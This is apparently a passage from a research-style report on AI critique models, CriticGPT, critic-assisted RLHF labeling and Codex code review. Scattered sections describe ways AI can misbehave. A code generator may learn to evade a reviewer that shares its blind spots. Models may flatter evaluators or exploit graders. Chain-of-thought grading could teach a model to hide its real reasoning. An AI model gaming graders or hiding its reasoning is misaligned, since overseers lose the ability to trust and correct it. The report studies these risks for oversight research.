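| None | 90.3% |
| Search results and quotes | 90.5% |
| Quotes, reasoning and verdicts | 89.3% |
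| Quotes, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 88.9% |

The two-point advantage of helping raters had almost disappeared. On the low-confidence sentences, individual raters were right 74.1% of the time without help and 70.0% when they saw everything, including the AI's confidence. Dividing the work between raters and the AI was still more accurate than using the AI alone, but the help did not benefit practiced raters and may have hurt them. OpenAI's trainers were experienced with Python, so they may be more like these raters than like the beginners.

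A developer could divide up code in a similar way, by having an AI review each program many times and sending the program to a person when the reviews disagree. But nobody checks the labels the AI is confident about. In the DeepMind experiment, the AI was right on about 92% of the sentences it was confident about, leaving about 125 wrong labels that no rater would have seen. With code, the unseen mistakes could include those a critic shares with ChatGPT.

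### Judging critiques instead of answers

If checking a critique is easier than finding a flaw, then perhaps checking a critique of a critique is easier still. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested this with 32 graduates, most of whom had worked full-time as data labelers. (This is a different team from the one that studied RLHF and misleading programs.)

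The questions were multiple-choice, mostly from Chinese exams, with 64 for each of five tasks. In the first stage, people answered a question and explained their reasoning. In the second, a person read two of these answers, wrote a critique comparing them and chose a final answer. In the third, a person read both answers and two of these critiques before choosing. People had up to 20 minutes for each stage.

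Accuracy rose at every stage, but the later stages also used more people's work. So the researchers compared the third stage with majority votes that took about the same total effort.

| Task | Answering | Judging two answers | Judging two critiques | Vote among answers | Vote among critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 55.8% | 60.8% |
| Mathematics | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 81.8% | 86.6% |
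| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% | 79.7% | 84.4% |
| Visual puzzles | 65.0% | 75.0% | 79.7% | 78.1% | 77.1% |
| Civil service exam | 69.7% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 83.6% | 84.9% |

Judging critiques did better than a vote among answers on every task, by 1.6 to 8.8 points. Its advantage over a vote among critiques was only 0 to 4 points, and 4 points is fewer than three of the 64 questions. The experiment therefore supports the idea that critiques help people judge answers, but it's weak evidence that a further layer of critiques adds much.

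The researchers then used harder questions and replaced the human answers and critiques with those of two Qwen models. People working alone got 43.8% of the mathematics questions and 34.4% of the English ones right. The larger Qwen model got 63.3% and 65.6%. When people judged two of its answers, they scored 68.8% and 67.2%, slightly above the model.

Adding the model's critiques changed these scores to 70.3% and 64.1%, and adding its critiques of those critiques changed them to 65.6% and 71.9%. Scores near 65% on 64 questions have a 95% margin of error of roughly 12 points, so these changes could easily be due to chance.

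Another problem is that Wen, Lou and colleagues removed questions that the models always got right or always got wrong. Their results therefore don't cover the cases where a person most needs to notice the error, when both of a model's answers are wrong and its critiques may well defend them.

Judging two answers with a critique of each is close to what RLHF trainers do in critic-assisted labeling. But an exam question has one correct option, while either of two programs may be partly right, and most code has no answer key.

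### How often people find a model's critiques correct

People who judge critiques also need to know how many to expect to reject. In *Counsel*, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) collected human verdicts on critiques of AI agents, models that use tools to work through a task in many steps. The agents either handled customer-service requests or wrote code to analyze data. Other models reviewed each step and explained any errors they saw. Three data scientists, each with more than ten years' experience, then judged the critiques.

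| Human verdict | All critiques | Critiques of coding work |
|---|---|---|
| Right step and right explanation | 555 (49%) | 66 (52%) |
| Right step, poor explanation | 289 (26%) | 37 (29%) |
| No error at that step | 287 (25%) | 24 (19%) |
| Total | 1,131 | 127 |

About half of the critiques were fully correct, and a quarter reported an error where there was none. The rest pointed to a real error but explained it badly. These might still help a trainer who read the right line and worked out the problem independently, but a trainer who trusted the explanation could misjudge how serious the error was.

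The reviewing model made a considerable difference. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B raised a false alarm in 41% of its critiques when set to reason briefly and in 16% when set to reason at length. According to the paper's abstract, the strongest reviewer correctly explained about 65% of errors, but no reviewer exceeded 60% in the totals.

To save time, Pisupati and colleagues had the data scientists review only the steps that a model had flagged. Even then, reviewing a run took about 20 minutes for customer service and 30 for coding. The dataset therefore gives an estimate of precision but not of recall, and a model that reported only the most obvious error in each run could score very well. The researchers could still compare models, and found that GPT-OSS-120B with long reasoning caught and correctly explained 33 coding errors, against 19 for a Qwen model.

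Of the studies here, this one used material closest to CriticGPT's, since some of it was model-written code. But the researchers used general-purpose models as reviewers and told them to report even inefficient steps, which probably produced more unnecessary complaints than a critic trained on human ratings would have. They also limited the coding tasks to ones that strong models could usually solve, which left fewer real errors to find.

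The three data scientists mostly gave the same verdicts on the 15 runs they all reviewed, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.78. CriticGPT's raters agreed less on whether a critique contained false problems. The data scientists judged one flagged step at a time and could see what the agent did next, which may have made the decision easier. The experiment doesn't show whether reading critiques improved anyone's judgment of the agents, because nobody judged the same runs without critiques.

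### When people write the critiques

The roles can also be reversed, with a person critiquing text that a model writes. Cen, Li and colleagues (2026) used this method to describe about 4,000 short videos in *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*. A model drafted a description, and a trained person wrote a critique explaining what was wrong or missing and how to fix it. The model then rewrote the description. If the new version still had errors, the person revised the critique.

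This lets the writer check the critique immediately. A vague complaint, such as that the man isn't wearing white, leaves out what the model should write instead, so the writer sees a poor revision and has to be more specific. One round was enough in 95% of cases.

The final descriptions averaged 405 words and took about 15 minutes per video. Untrained online workers spent about as long writing descriptions from scratch, but theirs averaged 110 words. On a five-point scale, the project's annotators rated the workers' descriptions 3.2, the model's drafts 3.9 and the corrected versions 5.0.

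Those ratings don't isolate the effect of the method. Only about 20 of more than 600 applicants qualified to write critiques, after exams and months of practice, and they earned bonuses for accuracy. The annotators also revised each description until it needed no changes, which is what the top score means. A fairer test would have had the same experts write some descriptions themselves.

Cen and colleagues also tested how the quality of critiques affects a model trained on them, a question that OpenAI's experiments left open. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to put specific faults into the human critiques and trained an open-weight model on each version of the critiques, along with the draft and corrected video descriptions. In one test, they measured how often the trained model scored the corrected description above the draft, where guessing would give 50%.

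| Critiques used in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Human critiques after a second person's review | 89.8% |
| Human critiques before that review | 73.1% |
| Critiques that no longer explain the fix | 67.2% |
| Critiques written by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.0% |
| Critiques with a necessary correction removed | 56.6% |
| Critiques with a false point added | 47.1% |

Having a second person review the critiques made a large difference, and the faulty versions did much worse. The two faulty versions didn't contain the same number of faults, because false points were also added to critiques of descriptions that were already correct, while the removals left those critiques alone. The lowest result, in the last row, therefore doesn't show that a false claim does more harm than a missing one. The test descriptions came from the same reviewed process as the best training data, which probably helped the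 model in the top row.

Describing videos is very different from labeling code. A person can see in a clip that the man is wearing black, but a subtle bug may show up only on an unusual input. The feedback loop would still work for code, because a trainer could describe a bug, have a model fix it and run the result to see whether the explanation was good enough. But the trainer would have to find the bug first.

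## Did OpenAI put critic-assisted labeling into production?

OpenAI does not appear to have confirmed that it put critic-assisted labeling into production. In June 2024, it announced that it was starting to build critics into its labeling work. Its later publications mention trainers, reward models and an AI code reviewer, but don't make clear whether trainers see critiques when they label answers for ordinary training. In December 2025, OpenAI researchers wrote that CriticGPT had not been suitable for practical deployment, though they may have meant only its use as a code reviewer for software developers.

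### The commitments of June 2024

In the CriticGPT announcement, OpenAI wrote that it was "beginning the work to integrate CriticGPT‑like models into our RLHF labeling pipeline". At the end of the post, it said it planned to scale the work further and "put it into practice". It gave no date for either step and didn't specify what share of labels trainers would produce with critiques or how it would judge the integration's success.

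These are fairly weak commitments. OpenAI could keep the first one just by starting the work, even if it later dropped the project. The phrase "CriticGPT-like models" allows for a different critic, so evidence that OpenAI stopped using CriticGPT wouldn't show that it had given up on critic-assisted labeling. Nearly all of the experiments were about code, but the labeling pipeline covers far more than that.

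Press coverage restated the announcement. The Decoder's *CriticGPT* stayed close to OpenAI's wording, reporting that the company "plans to integrate" such models. Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI Unveils CriticGPT to Review GPT-4’s Performance* went a little further, describing CriticGPT itself as "in the process of being integrated" into ChatGPT's labeling.

In the research paper, McAleese and colleagues also describe their trainers as contractors "used in production for both ChatGPT and CriticGPT". They mean that these people had produced data for both models. This doesn't show that the trainers had a critic's help when they labeled ChatGPT's answers.

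The experiments brought critics into OpenAI's labeling work in a limited way. Trainers used a critic when they tested their inserted bugs, but that data was for CriticGPT. The audit of answers rated "flawless" came very close to critic-assisted labeling, since trainers reviewed ChatGPT training data again with a critique to read. But McAleese and colleagues present it as an experiment and don't say whether OpenAI replaced the old ratings or trained ChatGPT on the new ones.

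### What the system cards disclose about trainers

The system cards OpenAI publishes with its major models describe safety tests and, much more briefly, training. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) lists training data that includes public information, information from partners, and information that "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate". The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) repeats this wording seven months later, and Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* quotes it from the card for the earlier models o3 and o4-mini.

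The wording fits almost any way of working. A trainer generates information by writing an answer from scratch, by picking the better of two programs unaided, or by picking it after reading a critique of each. OpenAI also used the same wording for all of these models, so it doesn't show whether the trainers' work changed from one model to the next.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a shorter section on training data, which no longer mentions human trainers, but people still helped create the data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a European Union disclosure form completed the day before the system card, says that OpenAI and its vendors create data for its models and that experienced professionals helped create examples of real-world knowledge work.

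OpenAI lists synthetic data in the same form, from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 and from unnamed specialized models that may generate examples for coding, safety and evaluation. Critiques could fit that description, but so could many other kinds of text. The form is about where training data comes from, and OpenAI's answers don't cover preference labels or the tools and instructions that trainers receive.

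The GPT-5 card does describe one case in which people and an error-finding model judged the same material. To measure how often GPT-5 made factual mistakes, OpenAI had a language model with web access extract claims from GPT-5's answers and check them. People assessed the claims independently and agreed with the model 75% of the time. When OpenAI inspected the disagreements, it found that the model tended to correctly identify more factual errors than the people did.

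That result resembles the CriticGPT experiments and is a reasonable argument for showing people what the model finds. But OpenAI was testing whether it could trust the model as a grader, so people had to judge the claims without its help. OpenAI was also measuring GPT-5's accuracy rather than collecting labels to train it.

### The sycophancy episode

In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a new version of GPT-4o because it was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. In its 2022 plan, the company had warned of a similar problem, in which models learn to tell their evaluators what they want to hear. Readers might therefore expect an account of what went wrong to discuss how people judge answers and whether they need help.

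The GPT-5 card describes a different remedy. OpenAI scored the model's answers for sycophancy in conversations resembling real use, and used the scores as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, sycophancy fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early tests with real users, sycophantic answers were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

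OpenAI doesn't say who or what assigned the scores used in training. A model probably did, because reinforcement learning needs scores for far more answers than people could read. People may have labeled examples to train that model. OpenAI may also have changed its labeling, but this part of the card doesn't mention a change.

### How little OpenAI discloses about labeling

In its December 2025 report, Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) gave OpenAI one point for each item of information the company had adequately disclosed. Several items concern the people who produce training data: where the developer gets new human-generated data, what instructions it gives, and how it pays and protects the workers. CRFM marked each of these "Not disclosed" and gave no points for them.

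OpenAI also got no points for disclosing the sources or purpose of its synthetic data. The first 20 items in the report all concern training data, and OpenAI earned one point on them, for information about its web crawler.

The item on instructions is the most relevant to critics. If a labeling form contained critiques, the instructions would probably tell trainers what to do with them, as they did in the CriticGPT experiments. The other items might not show whether trainers used critics, even if OpenAI answered them in full. For the item on the purpose of synthetic data, CRFM's example of a good answer describes a model writing candidate responses and people choosing between them to provide preference data. A developer could give that answer without revealing whether those people had an AI assistant.

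### Human judgments in 2026

*Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper by OpenAI researchers, describes reward models as the predominant way of aligning models with users' wishes in RLHF and says they learn from "millions of human preference judgments". Human judgments therefore still mattered at OpenAI as of March 2026, at least for chat.

The researchers wanted to find out what the reward models had picked up from all this data. Their method, called ARGO, trains a language model to write rubrics, which are lists of grading criteria in plain language. A second model, the judge, compares pairs of answers using a rubric. The rubric gets a better score the more closely the judge's preferences match those of the reward model. For each pair, the researchers measure the mismatch as

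KL = p × ln(p / q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) / (1 − q))

Here p is the reward model's probability that answer A is preferred, and q is the judge's. If the reward model gives 80% and the judge gives 60%, the mismatch is about 0.09. If both give 80%, it is zero. A rubric that keeps the mismatch low over many pairs is a readable approximation of what the reward model rewards.

Sodhi and colleagues applied this to reward models for two groups. Population A resembled ordinary ChatGPT users, while Population B were experts who knew OpenAI's policies better. One of the best rubrics for Population A ranked usable content, such as code and lists, above accuracy and valued it even if it had minor inaccuracies. The corresponding rubric for Population B put more weight on accuracy and following instructions. The groups saw different prompts and answers, so differences between the people explain only part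 of the difference between the rubrics.

Sodhi and colleagues warn that training on Population A's preferences could increase hallucinations that show up only on closer review. Critics were supposed to help with this problem, but the researchers don't mention whether anyone in either group saw critiques.

Some of these judgments may not have come from paid trainers. The researchers call Population A's data "user preference labels", and a ChatGPT user who picks between two answers is unlikely to get a critique of each. We therefore can't treat the "millions" as a count of labels that a critic might have assisted.

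The post also describes a reward model for web pages that scored a page with an attractive layout and broken buttons above a plainer one. The model learned from comparisons of appearance, so the raters may simply have judged appearance, as OpenAI asked. The example is therefore weak evidence that they had no critic to point out the broken buttons.

Given the scale of labeling, critiques would probably cover only some of the labels, even if OpenAI uses them. Suppose a trainer needs 20 minutes, the time limit in OpenAI's contest-problem experiment, to compare two answers and check the critiques. A million comparisons would then take about 333,000 hours, or roughly 170 people working full time for a year. OpenAI could pay for that, but it would make more sense to use critiques only for answers that are hard to judge.

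### "Wasn't suitable for deployment in practice"

The closest thing to a direct statement came on December 1, 2025, when Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI described a newer code reviewer. They wrote that earlier research such as CriticGPT had shaped their methods but "was designed for simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". They said the new reviewer adds reasoning, tools, access to a whole code repository, and targets for precision and speed "to clear the adoption bar".

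They may have meant only that CriticGPT was unsuitable for reviewing developers' code. Their post is about checking changes to real software projects, where developers will bypass a reviewer that is slow or noisy. CriticGPT read one block of code and couldn't open other files, so it would have missed many of the ways a change can break the rest of a project.

Those weaknesses matter less in labeling. A trainer comparing two short answers doesn't need a reviewer that can read a repository, and one who spends most of an hour on a critique can wait for a slow search. Trębacz and colleagues also argue that a model that checks code during training and a reviewer that comments for people face "fundamentally different problems" and need different designs. Critic-assisted labeling has features of both, because a person reads the comments but the result goes into training.

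On the other hand, the sentence isn't limited to developers, and "deployment in practice" sounds a lot like the 2024 plan to put the work "into practice". Trębacz was in a good position to know what became of that plan, because she wrote the June 2024 announcement with McAleese and ran the team experiments. If trainers had been using CriticGPT successfully for a year, she would have had good reason to phrase the sentence more carefully.

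The phrase "designed for simpler tasks" could also be a criticism of CriticGPT as a labeling tool. OpenAI acknowledged in 2024 that it had trained CriticGPT on quite short answers, and that trainers would need other methods to supervise agents on long and complex tasks. As ChatGPT took on more of those tasks, a critic for short blocks of code would have become less useful to trainers too.

The narrower meaning fits the context better, since the improvements listed in the next sentence are all for reviewing developers' code. Even if the researchers meant that CriticGPT was unsuitable for any practical use, they were describing CriticGPT and research like it. OpenAI planned to integrate "CriticGPT-like models", so it could have given trainers a better critic later. The statement is some evidence that CriticGPT itself never became a standard labeling tool, but very little evidence about its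 successors.

Trębacz and colleagues also mention people checking model-written comments. They tested the newer reviewer on problems that an earlier reviewing model had reported and people had verified. The people were judging the reviewer's comments to find out how good the reviewer was, not using them to choose between two answers, although this work can look much like critic-assisted labeling.

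A trainer's description of a form that showed critiques next to the answers would be strong evidence that the trainer's project used critic-assisted labeling, though one trainer may see only a small part of OpenAI's labeling. A job advertisement for people to assess AI-written code reviews would be much weaker evidence, because the work could be training a critic. A statement from a labeling vendor would have the same problem unless it explained what the trainers were rating and when they saw the critiques.

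### How to interpret the silence

OpenAI may never have adopted critics for labeling. Its own results gave it reasons to hesitate, including CriticGPT's high rate of reporting problems that did not exist and the lack of a clear benefit in the contest experiment. The breakup of the Superalignment team is a less convincing reason, because OpenAI announced its plan to use critics six weeks after the press reported the breakup.

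Alternatively, OpenAI may use critics without having disclosed it. The practical obstacles to at least a trial were small, since OpenAI already had a working form, trainers who had used it, and a critic whose caution it could adjust without retraining.

A third possibility is that automated graders took over some of the work before critic-assisted labeling became routine. Trębacz and colleagues wrote that OpenAI relies on automated checks when it trains models to write code. Where such checks replace human judgment, there is no labeler for a critic to assist. This explanation has the most support for code, where OpenAI had tested CriticGPT most thoroughly. It is less convincing for chat, where OpenAI was still training reward models on human preferences in 2026.

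More than one of these explanations could be true. OpenAI could have tried a critic with some trainers in late 2024, found it moderately useful, and then replaced both the critic and the trainers with an automated grader for most coding tasks. If that happened, its publications would look much the same as they do now.

How much the silence counts against adoption depends on how likely OpenAI would have been to disclose it. Let p be the probability, before considering the silence, that OpenAI adopted critic-assisted labeling, and let d be the chance that it would have disclosed this by now if it had. If we assume that OpenAI would never announce that it had dropped the plan, the probability of adoption given the silence is

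p × (1 − d) / (1 − p × d)

Starting from an even chance (p = 50%), the results are:

| Chance that OpenAI would have disclosed adoption | Probability of adoption, given silence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 47% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 9% |

The single point that Stanford CRFM gave OpenAI for its data disclosures suggests that d is low. But OpenAI does publicize some successes, and the December 2025 post, which described in detail how its engineers use the newer reviewer, would have been a natural place to mention that trainers used a critic too. A middling d seems reasonable, so OpenAI's silence makes adoption somewhat less likely but is far from ruling it out. The silence is even weaker evidence if OpenAI might also have announced that it had dropped the plan.

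In the table below, "confirmed" means OpenAI or its researchers have stated the claim. "Reported" claims come from the press without independent evidence. "Inferred" claims are conclusions that the available evidence supports but OpenAI hasn't stated. "Undisclosed" marks questions the publications discussed above don't answer.

| Claim or question | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI had begun work on integrating CriticGPT-like models into labeling by June 2024 | Confirmed | OpenAI's announcement |
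| Trainers used critiques to re-review some ChatGPT training data | Confirmed, as an experiment | McAleese and colleagues |
| CriticGPT "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice" | Confirmed as a statement, with unclear scope | Trębacz and colleagues |
| OpenAI's reward models still learned from human preferences in 2026 | Confirmed | Sodhi and colleagues |
| CriticGPT itself was being integrated into ChatGPT's labeling in 2024 | Reported | Analytics India Magazine |
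| The "wasn't suitable" statement is mainly about reviewing developers' code | Inferred | The surrounding text of the post |
| Automated checks reduced the need for critic-assisted labels on code | Inferred | OpenAI's use of such checks in training |
| Do trainers see critiques during ordinary labeling? | Undisclosed | No answer in the disclosures above |
| What share of labels is critic-assisted, and since when? | Undisclosed | No figure or date in the disclosures above |
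| What instructions do OpenAI's trainers receive? | Undisclosed | Stanford CRFM's assessment |
| Did critic-assisted labels improve any released model? | Undisclosed | No result in the disclosures above |

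## Where are critique models used now?

The use of critique models that OpenAI has documented best is code review for software developers. Codex, the company's agent for writing and editing software, includes a reviewer that comments on proposed code changes before developers merge them into a project. Trębacz and colleagues described this reviewer in December 2025. Models also grade other models' work during training. Neither use normally involves a human trainer who reads a critique and then labels an answer.

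### A reviewer that can see the whole project

According to Trębacz and colleagues, most earlier attempts at automated review gave a model only the diff (the lines a change adds and removes) and perhaps a little surrounding code. That is fast, but many bugs depend on code elsewhere. Suppose a developer changes a function so that it returns a waiting time in milliseconds instead of seconds. The diff looks fine, but a file outside it still treats the result as seconds, so the program waits a thousand times too long. The Codex reviewer can search the project for every use of the function and run the code to see what happens.

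| | CriticGPT | Codex reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| What it reads | A question and one block of code | A proposed change and the whole repository |
| Can it run code? | No | Yes |
| How it uses extra computation | Samples 28 critiques and picks one | Reasons and uses tools before commenting |
| Can it stay silent? | No, the search forces at least one comment | Yes |
| Priority | An adjustable balance, averaging four highlights | Precision over recall |
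| Who reads the comments | Trainers | Usually the developer responsible for the code |

OpenAI had people judge the comments that several versions of a GPT-5 code reviewer made on recent changes to popular open-source projects. When GPT-5 had only the diff and a default prompt, it found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. In OpenAI's tests, access to the repository and the ability to run code helped GPT-5 catch more critical problems with fewer false alarms, and training specifically for code review improved the results further.

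Engineers at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, first gave a diff to a language model and asked it to find bugs. According to Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026), the model hallucinated syntax errors and suggested error handling for functions that already had it. Cloudflare now runs up to seven specialized reviewers on each change, and a coordinating model removes duplicates and rates each problem's severity.

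### When a comment is worth posting

The preference for precision comes from a simple calculation. Trębacz and colleagues want the reviewer to post a comment only if this quantity is positive:

P(correct) × C_saved − C_verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm

C_saved is the cost that the developer avoids if the comment is right, C_verification is the cost of checking it, and C_false alarm is the damage if it's wrong. OpenAI gives no values, so take an invented case in which a correct comment saves 60 minutes, checking takes 10, and a false alarm wastes another 20. If p is the chance that the comment is right, its expected value in minutes is

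60p − 10 − 20(1 − p) = 80p − 30

This is zero at p = 0.375. The reviewer should therefore post the comment if it has more than a 37.5% chance of being right, which is lower than one might expect from a tool designed for precision. The threshold depends heavily on the costs:

| Invented case | Saved if right | Time to check | Lost if wrong | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bug | 60 min | 10 min | 20 min | 37.5% |
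| Ordinary bug that is hard to check | 60 min | 60 min | 20 min | 100% |
| Severe bug that is hard to check | 600 min | 60 min | 20 min | 13% |

A fairly doubtful warning about a severe bug can be worth posting, but a comment that takes as much time to check as it saves never is. Comments about style can have negative value even when they are correct. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of pointing out a typo in somebody's personal research notebook. Because these tradeoffs vary between projects, developers can tell the reviewer how picky to be, for example in an instruction file called AGENTS.md.

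Mistakes would have different consequences in labeling, because a trainer who believed a false alarm could put a wrong label into the training data. The balance OpenAI chose for developers is therefore weak evidence of the right balance for trainers.

### What OpenAI's usage figures measure

By late 2025, the reviewer was a routine part of OpenAI's engineering. The company published these figures:

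| Measure | OpenAI's figure |
|---|---|
| Share of OpenAI's internal code changes reviewed | 100% |
| External changes handled per day, October 2025 | Over 100,000 |
| Changes written entirely by Codex's cloud version that received comments | 36% |
| Comments on those changes that led the author to change the code | 46% |
| Comments on human-written changes that did so | 53% |
| Reactions to comments that were positive | Over 80% |

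These figures show that developers use the reviewer and often find its comments worth answering, but they are weaker evidence that the comments are right. A developer may make a suggested change because it is harmless and quicker than arguing, particularly since Codex often helps write the fix. A developer who leaves the code alone may agree with the comment but plan to deal with it later.

*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examines 54,713 AI-written review comments in 341 open-source Python projects. Project members had marked 54.8% of Codex's 2,267 comments as resolved, compared with 67.2% of Cursor's and 72.9% of Copilot's. The best predictor of whether someone resolved a comment was whether it included a ready-made code change. Long, complex comments were resolved less often. So how easy a comment is to act on seems to matter, as well as whether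 it is correct.

The same study examined 470 discussions of unresolved comments. In 114 of them, the developer had accepted the comment but hadn't marked it as resolved. In 67, the developer rejected the comment as incorrect, and in 112, the code was intentional. One developer replied to a warning about logging that the logs were meant to be in that place, which no reviewer could be sure of from the code.

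Codex's lower rate doesn't necessarily mean its comments are worse than Copilot's. Functional defects, meaning missing or wrongly implemented features, made up 88.6% of Codex's resolved comments and 18.1% of Copilot's. Copilot commented far more on documentation and alternative approaches, and developers may accept a documentation edit more readily than a claim that their program is broken.

CodeRabbit, another commercial code review tool, did worse by a stricter measure. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) examined 31,073 of its comments that had received a response from developers. Developers accepted 36.4% and rejected 56.3%, and the rest led to discussion. The sample excludes comments that developers ignored or fixed without responding.

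The difference between acceptance and correctness could matter more if OpenAI trains the reviewer on developers' responses. In a talk on the project, Trębacz said that deployment could provide extra training signals for recursive reward modeling, the central method of OpenAI's 2022 plan. Developers would then do part of the trainers' job by showing which critiques were useful, but they would also reward false comments that convinced them to act.

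### Counting the bugs that a reviewer misses

None of the figures above measure missed bugs. The reviewer would comment on about 360 of 1,000 changes written entirely by Codex. The 36% and 46% would be the same whether the other 640 changes contained five serious bugs or 200.

Trębacz and colleagues report that fewer merged changes now need follow-up fixes, which suggests the reviewer is catching bugs that would otherwise have been merged. They give no figure, and changes to OpenAI's coding models and engineering practices during the same period could also explain the drop.

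According to OpenAI, Datadog, which sells monitoring software, reconstructed code changes that had contributed to past incidents and ran Codex on each. The bugs in these changes had got past Datadog's existing checks, unlike the detected bugs in CriticGPT's tests.

*The 80% Threshold* (Vaughan, 2026), summarizing Anthropic's June 2026 report, says that a retrospective analysis found the company's automated review would have caught about 33% of past production bugs. That would make it a useful safeguard, but a clean review from such a system would be a poor guarantee that code has no bugs. The figure doesn't apply directly to Codex, which is a different reviewer, and a test on old bugs doesn't measure how many false alarms developers would have had to read to find the real bugs.

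### When the reviewer and the author are the same model

The Codex reviewer and the Codex code generator are the same underlying model given different tasks, so they may share blind spots, as CriticGPT and ChatGPT could. The generator could also learn to write code that the reviewer doesn't flag, without making the code better. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge they have no clean way to measure this.

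As a substitute, they compare how often developers act on the reviewer's comments, which is 46% of the time for Codex-written code and 53% for human-written code. They consider these rates similar enough to suggest that the reviewer is still effective on Codex's work. But if the reviewer and generator shared a blind spot, the reviewer would write no comment, and neither percentage would change. The two sets of changes probably differ too. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) found that 35.0% of CodeRabbit's comments on changes by Claude Code suggested restructuring, against 10.5% on changes by Copilot. This may be because the two agents get different tasks.

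A controlled test at OpenAI is a little more worrying. Researchers gave the newer reviewer varying amounts of computation and measured how many of the problems reported by an earlier reviewer it found. It found a large share even with a small fraction of the computation used to write the code. But it consistently found more of the known problems in human-written code than in Codex's, and cutting its computation reduced its performance more on Codex's code. This could be because the reviewer and Codex make the same errors, or because the bugs in Codex's code are harder to find. The test includes only problems that the earlier reviewer had found, so it probably understates how much both models miss.

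In her talk, Trębacz said the over-reliance she and her colleagues had warned about was already starting to appear. OpenAI monitors how many problems still get through, and she said the effect was not yet large.

### Experts who could not tell whether a comment was right

Trębacz also said that the very experienced software engineers OpenAI hired to evaluate the reviewer found it very hard to tell whether comments on other people's code were correct. She had trouble even with her own code. Several times she thought a comment was wrong, then found after an hour of investigation that Codex was right.

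This is awkward for critic-assisted labeling, which depends on trainers finding it easier to check a critique than to find the flaw themselves. Trainers nearly always judge code that somebody else wrote, and the contest experiment gave them 20 minutes per comparison. A careful trainer might run out of time checking a comment like the ones Trębacz describes, and reject it even though it was correct.

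The difficulty probably depends on the size of the task. The comment about /safedir concerned a few lines that a trainer could run on their own, while a comment on a large project can depend on conventions and plans that only its maintainers know. Her remark also makes OpenAI's human evaluation of the reviewer less certain, because the evaluation relied on such judgments.

### Less human review in 2026

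When OpenAI introduced GPT-5-Codex in September 2025, it recommended using its AI reviewer alongside human reviewers, not instead of them, according to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5 Codex Update*. Some teams have since given AI reviewers more authority.

One OpenAI team built an internal product in which Codex wrote every line, about a million in five months. The Japanese trade publication @IT reported in *5カ月でコード100万行を生成してソフトウェア構築 AIコーディングを生かすための工夫とは？* (2026) that the team gradually moved most of the reviewing to AI agents that reviewed one another's work, after people's capacity to test the product had become the bottleneck. In April 2026, OpenAI also described a separate agent that approves or denies risky actions by Codex in the user's place.

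In September, the technology press reported that OpenAI had let an AI block its engineers' code (Four Signals, *OpenAI gave an AI the power to block its own engineers’ code*, 2026). If that AI is the Codex reviewer, it can now block code as well as give advice on it.

@IT's *まだPRで疲弊してるの？* (2026) summarizes the rules Anthropic has published for reviewing its own code. Claude writes about 90% of the code for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Several Claude agents look for bugs in each change, others vote on every suspected bug, and the system posts only those that get enough votes. An open comment blocks the merge until someone fixes the problem or explains why it doesn't apply. A classifier then decides how many people must approve the change: none for low-risk changes, one for medium-risk and two for high-risk.

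From June to September 2026, the number of merged changes more than doubled, while the share that the team reversed fell by over 40%. These results are encouraging, but a team reverses only the mistakes it notices, and many other parts of the process changed too. The voting step may remove random false alarms without catching errors that all the Claude agents share.

Outside the AI companies, little Codex-written code seems to get a documented review. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) found that 98.2% of the Codex-written changes it examined received no review comments from people or bots. Someone may still have read the changes before merging them.

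### Automated graders

The other main use of models as judges is in training, where they score answers automatically. Some of these models write a critique before giving a score, but others give only a score and so aren't critique models.

Trębacz and colleagues explain that OpenAI wants its training-time checks on code to catch as many potential mistakes as possible, even if they raise more false alarms. The checks can also use extra information about the task, which removes the need to infer what the developer wanted.

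A hypothetical example shows why the priorities differ. Suppose half the answers during training are wrong, but only 5% of the changes developers submit for review contain a bug.

| | Sensitive checker | Cautious checker |
|---|---|---|
| Correct code it flags | 20% | 2% |
| Faulty code it flags | 95% | 60% |
| Unflagged training answers that are wrong | 6% | 29% |
| Flags on developers' changes that are false alarms | 80% | 39% |

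The sensitive checker is much better for training, because few of the answers it rewards are wrong and nobody spends time on its false alarms. But it would be a nuisance to developers, because only 20% of its flags are right, well below the 37.5% break-even point in the earlier example. For the cautious checker, 61% of flags are right.

Consistent false alarms would still do harm, as consistent labeling errors do. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model may learn overly cautious or stylized ways of writing code to get higher scores from its grader, which would make human review harder, so they train the reviewer for developers as a separate task.

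More recent disclosures confirm that OpenAI uses language models as graders. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes graders that read transcripts of a model's work and produce scores that inform the model's reward. In some training of recent OpenAI models, OpenAI accidentally gave these graders the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. If graders score that reasoning, a model may learn to write reasoning that looks good but hides what it is doing.

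In training guidelines on September 29, 2026, OpenAI recommended that automated graders not see the chain of thought and that developers tune these graders to penalize models that exploit their test environments, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI also called for manual review of the training datasets. A month earlier, Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported that the company was working to reduce behavior that exploits weaknesses in graders.

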